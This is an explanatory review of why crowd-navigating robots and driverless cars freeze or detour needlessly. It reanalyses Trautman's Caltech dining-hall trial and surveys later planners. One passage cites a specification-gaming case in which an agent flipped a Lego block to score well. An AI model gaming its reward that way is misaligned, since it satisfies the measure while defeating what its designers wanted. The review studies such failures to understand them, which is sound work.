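# Overcautious robots and driverless cars: freezing as a specification failure

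## What a collision-avoidance objective leaves out

A mobile robot crossing a crowded room sometimes stops because its software finds no gap between the people coming towards it, even though they would have stepped aside as they would for another person. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Similarly, a driverless car may brake for no reason that the driver behind can see, or wait at a junction for an opening that other drivers would have made for a more assertive car. Often nothing in the machine is broken. Its designers specified in detail that it must not hit anything, but included little or nothing about how people share a floor or a road.

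The usual definition of freezing concerns the planner, the part of a robot or driverless car that chooses its next movements from what the machine senses and predicts. According to *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's 2013 doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, a planner in complex enough surroundings rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists. That path matters to the definition because stopping is correct when there is none.

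Evasive movement is the less obvious form of freezing, because the robot keeps moving. It may go all the way round the group walking shoulder to shoulder when they were willing to let it pass. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, also include robots that waver between two directions. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Frozone*, warn that such wavering can lead to a collision. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024), in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch*, extend the idea to a driverless car creeping across an intersection, and argue that the problem begins at crowd densities well below those that stop a robot completely.

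The problem persists. A survey, *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), reports that planners trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) often stop or move too conservatively in crowds because most nearby actions look risky. *TASC* (2026), a paper on service robots, traces freezing to planners that do not model how people make room.

### How a planner arrives at standing still

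A planner works from forecasts of where each nearby person or vehicle will be over a short period. Each forecast covers a range of possible positions, which tends to widen the further ahead it looks. The planner compares candidate movements using an objective, the quantity its designers built it to minimise or maximise. In Trautman's version, the objective is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for colliding with anyone. Some objectives have more terms. The learned planner that Sathyamoorthy and colleagues build on is rewarded for reaching its goal quickly, not oscillating, heading towards the goal and, most importantly, avoiding collisions. None of these terms describes what the people nearby expect of the robot.

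Let r stand for one path the robot might take, and h for one combination of paths the people might take. The planner then scores r as

J(r) = Σ p(h) × c(r, h)

which means: take the cost c of each combination, weight it by its probability p, and add up the results. (Trautman writes an integral, since paths vary continuously.) The planner picks the r with the lowest score. It does not follow that path to the end, though. The robot carries out a short piece of it, takes in new observations, and the planner solves the problem again from the new position. Engineers call this receding horizon control, and they use it because working out in advance the best response to every possible sequence of observations is intractable.

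Now suppose the designers price a collision at 10,000 points and a second of delay at 1. The numbers are invented; only the ratio matters. If standing still counts as free of risk, waiting one second beats moving as soon as the estimated chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. In a crowd few steps forward will pass that test, because a person a metre away could always turn. A second later the planner runs the comparison again. The second already lost does not enter the new sum, the people are still there, and waiting wins again. Nobody ever chose a ten-minute halt. It accumulates from one-second waits, each of which was cheap. (For a car in moving traffic, standing still is not free of risk at all, which makes the same arithmetic worse.)

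*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a similar loop called "paralysis". A robot has two nearly equal routes, and at every replanning cycle, doing nothing for the moment scores slightly better than committing to either, so the robot keeps planning and never starts moving.

A larger penalty for delay would get the robot moving sooner by making it accept more estimated risk in exchange for time everywhere, including in front of people who will not give way. If the planner overestimates risk because it ignores people's readiness to step aside, the larger penalty does not correct the estimate. Some planners also assign no penalty to collisions. In one of the formulations that Sun and colleagues analyse, a path must meet a fixed safety threshold, and a path that falls short is excluded however large the penalty for delay.

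### Written rules, physical constraints and operating norms

Designers know how to give a planner written rules. Traffic law requires a car to stop at a red light and stay under the speed limit, and both rules translate fairly directly into conditions that software can check. Physical constraints can also be handled, and they don't depend on what anyone wants or expects. A car's braking distance grows roughly with the square of its speed, and a robot 60 centimetres wide will not fit through a 50-centimetre gap.

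An operating norm is an unwritten expectation about how people share space. For example, drivers edge forward to claim a turn at a junction. They also don't stop on a clear road without visible cause, and the driver behind relies on that. These norms are harder to write down than a car's braking distance, partly because nobody has published an authoritative list, but more fundamentally because they depend on how other people interpret an action. Edging forward works as a claim only if another driver sees it and holds back. A planner can therefore use such a norm only if its predictions account for how other people respond to what it does, and many planners' predictions do not.

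### Predicting people as if the robot were absent

In the formula above, r appears in the cost but not in the probability p(h), so the forecast of where people will go is the same whether the robot advances, waits or turns away. This is the independence assumption, that people will not react to the robot. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, attributes it to nearly every study of navigation among people before 2010. The design is usually called "predict-then-act", which he considers a misnomer because the robot's action influences how people respond. A robot becomes overcautious if it underestimates how much people will cooperate, and overaggressive if it overestimates this.

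Sun and colleagues consider a minimal case of overcaution, in which a robot and a pedestrian approach the same door from opposite sides. The door is wide enough for both at once. The robot's software first forecasts that the pedestrian will walk straight through without making room for the robot, and then plans around that forecast. That leaves the robot no room, so it dodges. The pedestrian would probably have shifted over a little, and both would have gone through.

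The effect gets worse with more people. Each person's forecast covers a patch of floor, and the patch is larger when the forecast is cautious. Fan and colleagues explain that together these patches can block every movement open to the robot. More precise forecasts are not enough to solve this, because Trautman proved that even perfect knowledge of everyone's path does not prevent freezing in a dense enough crowd. Much research went into more precise models of how individuals walk, on the reasonable assumption that the forecasts were too vague.

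His alternative is to replace p(h), the prediction of people alone, with a joint model, p(r, h), which predicts the robot and people together, each adjusting to the other. He also considered a simpler repair, p(h | r), in which people's paths depend on the robot's and everyone gives way to it. He rejected it because it assumes the robot can control the crowd, which would probably make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The joint model treats the robot as one more walker. It starts from the assumption that people will cooperate, but observations can override this. If someone keeps coming without yielding, perhaps because they have not seen the robot, the robot goes around them.

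A joint model can still be wrong about how much people will yield. In their doorway example, Sun and colleagues coupled the two forecasts but kept the pedestrian's willingness to deviate fixed at its open-floor value. The model predicted that the pedestrian would slow down and then dart through the gap, and the robot planned a similarly overaggressive move. They conclude that the willingness to make room has to change within the model during the encounter. Their evidence is a single example, which they call anecdotal, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

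### When a stop is a specification failure

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, written for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) define specification as conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want) from the design specification (the proxy they actually write) and the revealed specification (what the system does). In their example, a robot has to carry a mug from one place to another in reasonable time without breaking anything. The proxy might reward the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. To extend their example, if the table is cluttered and the distance term is weighted heavily enough, the robot scores best by leaving the mug where it is.

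Freezing is a specification failure when the robot does what its objective and rules say, but the result is bad because they omit something its designers or the public wanted. The better-known examples of specification failure look more like cheating. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. A frozen robot has found no such loophole, but it also scores well while producing an outcome nobody asked for.

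Researchers use the term "specification" more or less broadly. Rudner and Toner confine it to the objective and exclude the specification of the model. On that reading, a robot that freezes because of the independence assumption has a bad model of people, but its objective may be fine, because moving from p(h) to p(r, h) leaves the cost c unchanged. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and false assumptions that never occurred to the designer. The broad sense suits machines that move among people, because the same norm can be missing from the cost or from the prediction, with the same effect on the person blocked in the corridor. But if stretched far enough, it would include every error in a machine's model of the world, even a camera's misreading, and the diagnosis would then explain nothing.

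A stop is a specification failure only if it follows correctly from an incomplete objective, or from an incomplete assumption built in alongside it. A car that halts because a child has stepped off the kerb has made a warranted stop, as a careful driver would. If the car halts because its sensors registered a drifting plastic bag as a solid obstacle, the cause is a sensing error, and the planner responded appropriately to the data it received. In a specification failure, the robot has located everyone correctly and its planner has calculated the risks exactly as the designers instructed, but it still stops in front of people who would have let it by.

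The three look alike to a bystander, and telling them apart takes some care even with access to the software. *The Irrational Machine* lists among the possible causes of paralysis both a map that flickers between two interpretations, which is a perception problem, and collision margins so conservative that they rule out every first step, which is a design choice. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues' formal definition of freezing covers people standing still close to the robot, with gaps between them narrower than twice the minimum distance the robot must keep from obstacles. Stopping is warranted if that distance reflects the width of the robot's body, because the robot cannot get through. If most of it is a comfort margin that the designers added, the robot might have fitted with a smaller one.

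The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) makes a version of the same distinction for car makers. It covers vehicles that behave hazardously although their electronics have no faults, and it separates insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies. Its examples of causes include a function that cannot correctly perceive its environment and unexpected behaviour due to the decision algorithm or to "divergent human expectations". The standard concerns hazards, so it would seem not to cover a stop that wastes time without endangering anyone.

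Actual incidents tend to be messier than these definitions, and one halt can have several causes, but two questions sort most of them. The first is whether a careful person in the same place would also have stopped. If not, the second is whether better sensing or prediction alone would have prevented the failure. Here, "prediction alone" means more accurate forecasts of each person or vehicle separately. A joint model goes beyond that because it adds an assumption the designers had left out, that people respond to the machine. If better sensing or separate forecasts would have been enough, the halt was not a specification failure.

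## A robot in a university dining hall

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, argued that a robot that ignores people's reactions will freeze in a dense enough crowd, even with better forecasts of each person, the obvious remedy for a robot that stops too often. In his doctoral thesis, Trautman worked out the case in which the planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, then tested the idea in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). They called it the first extensive field trial of a robot in natural crowds and published enough detail for others to check their main result.

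### Freezing with perfect forecasts

The argument starts from the expected cost J(r), which averages the cost c(r, h) of a robot path r over all the combinations of paths h that people might take. Suppose first that nothing is uncertain. The planner knows every pedestrian's path in advance, so p(h) puts all its weight on a single combination, h*, and the average has only one term:

J(r) = c(r, h*)

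The planner now has to find a path between fixed tracks, as if someone had drawn every diner's walk on the floor and marked the times. If more people enter a room of the same size, their tracks take up more of the floor, and the lowest penalty among the robot's remaining paths rises. Trautman concludes that this minimum penalty rises without bound as the number of people grows. When the uncertainty is restored, each person might be in more places, which in his view can only raise the minimum further, so a planner with ordinary forecasts freezes too.

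Trautman presents this as a proof. Parts of it are, but other parts need conditions that he does not state.

J(r) reduces exactly to c(r, h*). The lowest cost never falls when somebody joins an otherwise unchanged crowd, provided that an extra person never lowers the cost of a path. The best path through the larger crowd would have the same or a lower cost without the newcomer's penalty, and the smaller crowd may allow a path with a lower cost still. The lowest cost may also stay the same, for example when the newcomer stands in a far corner.

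Whether the lowest cost grows "without bound" depends on how the cost function counts collisions, and the thesis says only that the function models path length plus penalties for colliding with anyone. If a collision adds a flat 10,000 points however many people the robot hits, the lowest cost can never exceed 10,000 plus the length of the longest path the robot could drive. If the penalties add up, and each person adds at least some small positive amount ε wherever the robot goes in the room, then n people add at least n × ε and the total grows without limit. A penalty that fades smoothly with distance meets this condition, because distances in a finite room are limited. If collisions are banned outright, the cost becomes infinite once people block the last open route, which takes only a finite number of them. This case is probably closest to a real cafeteria, where the number of people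 is limited.

A high cost also doesn't by itself make the robot stop. Trautman uses "freezing robot problem" for the growth of the cost itself, but a planner chooses by comparing options. If each extra person added 50 points to every option, the planner would choose exactly as before. The robot stops only if the cost of waiting stays below the cost of moving, or if the planner rejects every path above a fixed level of risk. Many planners work in one of these ways, but explaining the freeze by rising cost requires assuming that this robot's planner does too.

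The step that puts uncertainty back is true on average, though not in every case. Suppose someone is certain to block the only doorway, so that going through costs 10,000. A vaguer forecast that gives them a 50% chance of being there puts the expected cost at 5,000, which is lower. What always holds is

min over r of [Σ p(h) × c(r, h)] ≥ Σ p(h) × [min over r of c(r, h)]

On average, a planner that must choose a path before people's movements are known can't do better than one that chooses afterward. Trautman's argument needs only this result, because if the better-informed planner has no good paths left in a dense crowd, the worse-informed one has none either.

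So the argument holds under some conditions, but it depends on what "perfect knowledge" means. Here it means the planner knows the paths people will follow, assuming the robot doesn't affect them. Real people would step aside, so those paths are wrong as soon as the robot sets off, however precisely the planner knows them.

### Who gives way

Trautman sorts forecasts by who has priority: people under p(h), the robot under p(h | r), and neither under the joint model p(r, h). The freezing argument is his reason for rejecting the first. His objection to the second, that it makes for an overbearing robot, covers only one version of it. By the ordinary rules of probability, p(r, h) = p(h | r) × p(r), so every joint model already contains a forecast of how people respond to the robot. That forecast could have a person yield half the time, or never. Trautman's complaint applies when it has everyone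 yielding always, and he did not run a planner of that kind in the dining hall. (Some later planners for cars do choose their moves by the responses they expect from other drivers.)

The two approaches differ more in how the planner uses the forecast. A planner that uses p(h | r) chooses the robot's path and treats people's responses as a consequence. Trautman's planner finds the most probable pair (r, h), the combination in which everyone's movements fit together best, then drives the robot's half and relies on people to supply theirs. Trautman and colleagues note that this assumes the prediction correctly describes how people behave, and add that "presumably, this is untrue." As a safeguard, the planner replans about ten times a second, so it soon detects when a person doesn't yield.

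### Interacting Gaussian processes

The joint model used in the dining hall is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process here is a probability distribution over whole paths. It has an average path and a covariance, which describes how far the walker may stray from that average and how closely their positions at different moments are related. Trautman fitted its parameters to recorded tracks of diners. The model treats a walker's destination as if it were a measurement of their final position.

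Let z stand for the observations so far, with z_R for those of the robot and z₁ to zₙ for those of the n people. The model is

p(r, h | z) = (1/Z) × ψ(r, h) × p(r | z_R) × p(h₁ | z₁) × … × p(hₙ | zₙ)

The terms after ψ are separate forecasts, one for each walker, including the robot. Multiplied together without ψ, they would just be the independence assumption again. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it has no effect on which paths come out best. The interaction is all in ψ, which multiplies one factor for every pair of walkers at every time step:

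factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² / 2s²)

Here d is the distance between the two walkers at that moment, α (between 0 and 1) is the strength of the repulsion, and s is the safety margin. Trautman set α between 0.9 and 0.99, and took s from the smallest distance between two pedestrians in his data. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two walkers are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are one safety margin apart, 0.87 at two margins and 0.99 at three. A combination of paths that brings two walkers very close therefore becomes improbable, whether or not one of them is the robot.

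Both the thesis and the 2013 paper print the formula with the distance d unsquared, but a caption in the thesis has d². The squared version is almost certainly right. The thesis later treats these exponentials as Gaussian curves, which requires the square, and without it the exponent would not be a pure number. Parameters from an early test on video also support the square. Trautman set s to 13 pixels, about the width of a person. With α = 0.99 and the distance squared, the factor reaches one half at 15 pixels. With the distance unsquared, it would not reach one half until about 230 pixels, more than half the length of a typical walk in that video, so people on opposite sides of the scene would repel each other.

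The formula has no exact solution once ψ is in it, so the planner samples. It draws a path for each walker from that walker's own forecast, with likelier paths drawn more often, then combines the paths and weights the combination by ψ. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the best combination, then repeats the process. In a later paper, Trautman acknowledged that this procedure is sure to find the best answer only with infinitely many samples. With a realistic number, the planner may never draw the combination in which several people each shift a little at once. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, tested a related method that drew 100,000 random combinations at each step. In 62% of 181 short runs, its path was over a quarter longer than the one a person had taken. They classed this as freezing behaviour, so a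 joint model can also freeze if the planner searches it badly.

They also criticised the repulsion term. The covariance in each forecast already expresses how far a walker may deviate from their intended path, so they considered a separately tuned s or α an unwarranted extra assumption that might not hold for another crowd. They wrote that very little was known about what form the cooperation term should take.

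### Three people abreast

A small example shows where the joint model differs from a non-cooperative one. Its numbers are invented, and it covers only the moment of passing. Three people walk abreast towards a robot, with their centres at −0.7, 0 and 0.7 metres across the corridor. The robot is heading for 0.35, between the middle person and the one at 0.7, but the gap is too narrow for it. Let s be 0.5 metres and α be 0.99. The forecast for each person is a bell curve around their present line with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the robot's has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

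Three combinations are worth comparing. In the first, everybody goes straight on. In the second, the people go straight on and the robot swings out to 1.5 metres to go round them. In the third, the robot goes straight on and the people make room by moving to −0.9, −0.25 and 0.95 metres, and nobody shifts more than 25 centimetres.

| Combination | Likelihood of the separate paths (straight on = 1) | ψ | Product |
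|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes straight on | 1.00 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Robot goes round | 0.07 | 0.278 | 0.020 |
| People open up | 0.40 | 0.139 | 0.056 |

The joint model scores the combination in which people make room for the robot nearly three times as high as the detour. A non-cooperative planner leaves that combination out because it assumes people will keep to their forecast paths. On that assumption, going through scores 0.017 and the detour scores 0.020, so the planner takes the detour. Both planners have the same information about where each person is heading.

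The result depends heavily on how flexible the people are. If their standard deviation is 0.15 metres instead of 0.3, the product for opening up falls to 0.004 and the robot goes round under the joint model as well. This is a weak point, because the model uses the standard deviation to represent both the planner's uncertainty about where someone will go and that person's willingness to move. A diner can be unpredictable and quite unwilling to step aside. Trautman and Patel called their own version of this measure impoverished.

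Before the trial, Trautman compared the planners on video shot from above a doorway at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. In ten runs, he gave each planner the start and end points of a real pedestrian who had walked through a crowd. Across the individual runs he lists, the pedestrians' paths averaged 378 pixels, the cooperative planner's 370 and the non-cooperative planner's 403. Even with its longer paths, the non-cooperative planner passed within 8 pixels of someone in one run and 11 in another, both less than a person's width. The people in the video had already made room for the real pedestrian, so the test could show that the cooperative planner predicted the gap, but not that people would make room for a robot.

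### The trial

The robot's workspace in the dining hall was about 20 square metres of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, where diners crossed in all directions. The robot, a wheeled Pioneer 3-DX with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second, had to travel 6 metres in a straight line through the middle. Signs at the doors warned of a robot, but nobody told the diners how to behave. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received the tracks of only the five people most likely to collide with the robot, roughly what sensors on the robot might have provided.

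Trautman and colleagues compared five ways of steering. The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's path and kept clear of it. The basic cooperative planner used the formula above with one known destination per person. The multiple-goal cooperative planner allowed for several possible destinations, which it learned from the places where diners lingered. A reactive planner drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed. Finally, six people took turns steering the robot by remote control.

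The team tested for about three months and collected 488 completed runs out of around 800 attempts. The "completed" runs include those that ended in an emergency stop, since the totals for the five methods (126, 89, 108, 80 and 85) add up to 488. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains what happened to the other 300 or so attempts. If the team discarded more of them for one planner than for another, that could have biased the comparison in either direction.

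An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of a person and neither of them was making progress towards avoiding a collision. (The thesis applies the same rule to walls.) A run that ended this way counted as unsafe. In a dense crowd the robot is within a metre of somebody most of the time, so whether a run counted as unsafe depended on the operator's judgement of progress. Trautman, who had designed the cooperative planners, was the operator in every run. He tried to behave the same way each time but acknowledged that his presence probably influenced the crowd.

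The non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its 126 runs, the basic cooperative planner in 28% of 89, and the multiple-goal cooperative planner in 19% of 108. The headline result, that ignoring cooperation made an unsafe run about 3.3 times as likely, compares the non-cooperative planner with the multiple-goal one.

The reactive planner had no unsafe runs, but it was the one that literally froze. It looked half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop from full speed, ruled out every speed with too high a risk of collision, and chose the fastest that remained. When the crowd was denser than about 0.55 people per square metre, every forward speed was too risky, and the robot stood still until the crowd thinned. People steering the same robot got through denser crowds, so it did not need to stop. It stopped partly because its simple planner could not steer around anyone.

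The density figures work better as a relative scale than as literal counts. Trautman describes 1 person per square metre, the top of the scale, as a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. What appears to be the same screenshot has two captions in the thesis, one giving nearly 1 person per square metre and the other 20 people in 10 square metres, or 2 per square metre.

### Checking the ratio of 3.3

Some planners faced denser crowds than others. The paper reports unsafe runs for seven ranges of density, and in an eighth, the lowest, no run was unsafe. Subtracting the runs in the other seven ranges from the totals gives the number of runs in the lowest.

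| Density range | Non-cooperative | Basic cooperative | Multiple-goal cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (emptiest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (fullest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |
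| All | 80 of 126 | 25 of 89 | 21 of 108 |

The four most crowded ranges account for 46% of the non-cooperative planner's runs but only 19% of the multiple-goal planner's. Over a third of the basic cooperative planner's runs were in the least crowded range, where nothing went wrong with any planner. Neither the paper nor the thesis mentions assigning planners to runs at random, which would have tended to even out these differences.

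A fairer comparison estimates how the cooperative planners would have done in the crowds that the non-cooperative planner faced. In range 2, for example, the multiple-goal planner was unsafe in 2 of 30 runs. At that rate, 1.3 of the non-cooperative planner's 19 runs would have been unsafe. Across all ranges, the multiple-goal planner would have been unsafe in about 40 of 126 runs (32%), while the non-cooperative planner was actually unsafe in 80. The ratio of their unsafe rates falls from 3.3 to about 2.0. For the basic cooperative planner, it falls from 2.3 to about 1.5. These reweighted figures are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

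The ratio depends somewhat on the choice of crowd, and would be about 2.4 if the non-cooperative planner had met the multiple-goal planner's easier crowds instead. There were also few runs. If the runs are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.7 around the 2.0 and 1.1 to 2.0 around the 1.5. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they assume the multiple-goal planner would always fail in ranges 7 and 8, where it failed in all five of its runs. Without those two ranges, its ratio would be 2.7.

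Reweighting can't correct for the planner's effect on how long a run lasts, which matters because each run's density is an average over its duration. A run that ends in an emergency stop after five seconds gets the average density of those five seconds, while a robot that gets through a dense patch may continue into a thinner one, which lowers its run's average. This could explain some of the apparent link between density and danger.

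In every range from 2 to 6, both cooperative planners were unsafe less often than the non-cooperative one, so it seems fairly certain that cooperation improved safety. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and there is little sign of one in the fullest crowds. Trautman and colleagues say that the multiple-goal planner performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. That can only refer to travel time in the runs that reached the goal, because all five of the planner's runs in the two fullest ranges were unsafe, while the humans' safety record was perfect by definition, since the operator never stopped them.

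The comparison with the basic cooperative planner is the most relevant to whether freezing is a specification failure, because it separates the effect of cooperation from that of forecast quality. The non-cooperative planner modeled individuals in more detail, with several possible destinations for each. The basic cooperative planner used a cruder model that accounted for people adjusting, and it was still safer. If better forecasts of each person were the remedy, the non-cooperative planner should have been safer. The reweighted ratio of 1.5 is weaker evidence for this than the published 2.3, and its interval comes close to 1.

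### Walls and stopped robots

Trautman observed that the non-cooperative planner, which planned as though the robot were invisible, found no safe path through the crowd and sent the robot creeping along the walls of the test area. The robot did not steer precisely enough for that, and many of these runs ended in an emergency stop, which helps explain the planner's record. The route was the safest according to the planner's forecasts, but it was a bad one in this room. When the cooperative planners sent the robot through the middle, people made room for it, and it stayed clear of the walls.

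This explanation limits how far the 63% applies elsewhere. The published counts don't separate near-collisions with people from near-collisions with walls. A more precise robot, or the same robot in a hall with more open floor at its edges, might have made the same detours but been stopped less often. It would then have appeared slow in the trial rather than unsafe.

People also had to notice the robot before they would make room for it. Its first version had a camera on a single arm and a laptop on its back, and diners hardly saw it once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The team gave it three camera arms, so that it took up roughly the space of a human torso. They also gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face, at a height of about four feet. They kept it moving even when a collision was imminent: the multiple-goal planner stopped the robot's forward motion but kept turning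 it on the spot towards each new path it evaluated. One diner worked out what the robot was doing and kept stepping in front of it, which the team came to call the robot dance.

The reactive planner stopped the robot. "A completely stopped robot is hard for a human to understand," Trautman and colleagues wrote, because a bystander can't tell whether it is switched off or waiting for them to pass. They report this as an observation, without interviews with diners or measurements of how people reacted. If they are right, stopping can prolong the delay, because people who can't tell that the robot is trying to pass have no reason to make way. The formula for interacting Gaussian processes doesn't capture this effect. Its repulsion term depends only on the distance between walkers, so it predicts the same cooperation from people who have noticed and understood the robot as from people who think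 it is switched off, until their movements show otherwise.

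## Crowd robots since the dining-hall trial

The dining-hall trial suggested that robots freeze because their planners lack a model of how people make room. Later work supports this only in part. Several groups have reduced freezing by changing what a planner observes or what its objective penalises, without predicting how people would respond to the robot. Another group gave real robots forecasts that assumed cooperation and found no clear benefit.

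Frozone, an algorithm that Sathyamoorthy and colleagues published in 2020, is an early example. It identifies the pedestrians closing in on the robot, projects where each will be a short time later, and draws an outline round those points, like a rubber band round pegs. If the robot is heading into the outline, it turns aside by a small angle, passing behind the nearest person where it can. The robot stays out of places where it would freeze, so it never tests whether anyone would step aside. This works only while there is open floor to turn into. Above about one person per square metre, the software switches to a learned collision-avoidance planner, and Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot eliminate freezing without people's cooperation.

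### Crowds denser than those in training

A planner trained in moderate crowds may fail in denser ones. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot in a 3-by-3-metre arena with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21 (2.3 per square metre). They ran 500 episodes per planner at each density and counted one as a safe success if the robot reached its goal without touching anyone.

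Their comparison included three other learned planners and two that use fixed formulas. One of the formula-based planners, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), looks for a velocity that avoids everyone, assuming each party makes half of the necessary correction. With 11 pedestrians, the new planner had a safe success rate of 96% and ORCA 95%. With 21, the new planner reached 86% and ORCA 75%. Two of the other learned planners, SARL and DS-RNN, fell to about 10% and 12%. The abstract's margin of over 60 points applies only to those two, because the third, LSTM-RL, which used the new planner's method of encoding the crowd, also reached 75%.

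That encoding accounts for most of the gain. The planner receives data on a fixed number of the nearest pedestrians, sorted by distance, plus a few summary figures for the whole crowd. When Zhang and colleagues removed the cap on the number of neighbours, inputs that had stayed constant during training began to vary in larger crowds, and the safe success rate with 21 pedestrians fell to 2%. Without the sorting, it was 15%.

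Zhang and colleagues also changed the training reward, adding a penalty for closeness to people that shrinks as the space around the robot fills up. With 21 pedestrians, this planner had a safe success rate of 86%, compared with 80% both for a planner without the extra penalty and for one whose penalty did not shrink. The gain is only about twice its standard error over five training runs, so it is only suggestive. They justify the scaling on numerical grounds, because it stops the penalty from swamping the robot's incentive to reach its goal. The scaling also resembles an operating norm, since people accept closer neighbours in a packed room than in an empty one.

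So the improvement came from steadier inputs and, probably, a better objective, not from a model of mutual adjustment. ORCA has mutual adjustment built in, and Zhang and colleagues gave it every pedestrian's true position and velocity, but it still froze more as the crowd thickened because it ran out of velocities that satisfied all its constraints. Assuming that people will do a fixed half of the avoiding is evidently not enough. It is unclear how much this reveals about real cooperation, because the simulated pedestrians follow a rule-based controller and the paper doesn't specify whether it makes them give way to the robot.

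### How far ahead to plan

A planner's horizon is how far ahead in time it forecasts and plans. A robot with a short horizon reacts late, while one with a long horizon becomes overcautious because it has to allow for movements that may never happen. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, let the robot reset its horizon at each step. A neural network labels each nearby pedestrian as cooperative or uncooperative, based on how they have been moving. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses the labels to set the horizon. The planner then works out a path over that horizon, keeping a smaller safety distance from cooperative people.

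The test crowd had 20 simulated pedestrians, of whom none, 5 or 10 reacted to the robot. The rest ignored it. The table gives percentages from 250 random cases for each setting, but omits the setting where 5 reacted. GST-RL is a learned planner that predicts people's paths and tries to stay out of them. The last column is the share of time steps in which the robot came closer to someone than the safety distance.

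| Planner | Pedestrians who react | Reached goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 0 of 20 | 87.6 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 25.8 |
| Shi and colleagues | 10 of 20 | 96.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 20.4 |
| GST-RL | 0 of 20 | 82.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 12.5 |
| GST-RL | 10 of 20 | 89.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 11.5 |
| ORCA | 0 of 20 | 66.4 | 24.4 | 9.2 | 28.2 |
| ORCA | 10 of 20 | 84.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 24.2 |

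The new planner almost never ran out of time, which suggests that it seldom froze for long. This is partly because it took more risks. It was too close to someone about twice as much of the time as GST-RL, and it collided slightly more often when pedestrians did not react to the robot. With 10 reactive pedestrians, however, it had fewer collisions as well as fewer timeouts, which greater risk-taking alone would not explain.

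The planner estimates who will cooperate, but it projects everyone in a straight line at their current speed. The labels affect only the horizon and the distances the robot keeps. The planner therefore uses a better reading of people to change the robot's objective, rather than to build a joint model. Shi and colleagues have deferred publishing the results of removing each component, so nobody can yet tell how much the horizon and the labels each contributed. They also describe experiments on a real robot but give no figures for them.

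The ORCA rows may be the most informative, because the same planner's success rate rose by 18 points when half of the pedestrians reacted to the robot. That is more than the gap between GST-RL and the new planner in either setting. A simulation's result therefore depends heavily on how its designers make people behave. If simulated people ignore the robot, a model of mutual adjustment has nothing to predict. If they react by a fixed rule, a planner can learn to rely on that rule, which real people may not follow.

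### Cooperative forecasts among real people

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of human motion on real robots. Pairs of people built towers of coloured blocks at tables round the edge of a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot travelled between the same tables at up to 0.3 metres per second. The analysis covers 80 people, half at the University of Michigan with a slim 25-kilogram robot and half at a laboratory in Toulouse with a bulky 227-kilogram one.

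Each pair worked alongside the robot five times. The controller and its objective stayed the same, and only the forecast changed:

- no forecast at all, so that the robot took no account of people
- everyone stays where they are
- everyone keeps their current speed and direction
- a neural network, the Human Scene Transformer, predicts everyone's movements together, with the robot included as one of the group
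- a planner called CoHAN computes paths for the people and the robot jointly, on the assumption that both sides cooperate equally

Teams were slightly less productive at both sites when forecasts were more accurate, and accuracy had no significant effect on how uncomfortable people felt. Neither cooperative model did clearly better than the simpler ones. People took less direct paths around the robot when it used CoHAN than with any other forecast, and found it more frustrating than when it forecast that everyone would stand still. The robot that ignored people beat both cooperative models on the combined productivity of people and robot. Some participants also found it more predictable, but it caused more discomfort than the Human Scene Transformer did.

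To find out why, Stratton and colleagues estimated how much the robots and the people each did to avoid collisions. Their score is positive when a person or robot moves to avoid a projected collision and negative when they move further into one. The robots averaged 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, while the people averaged −0.04 and 0.02. People left most of the avoiding to the robot, and in Michigan their movements on average made projected collisions slightly worse. They suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, which would fit what happened with the first, slimmer robot in the dining hall, but they cannot separate the effect of the robot's size from other differences between the sites.

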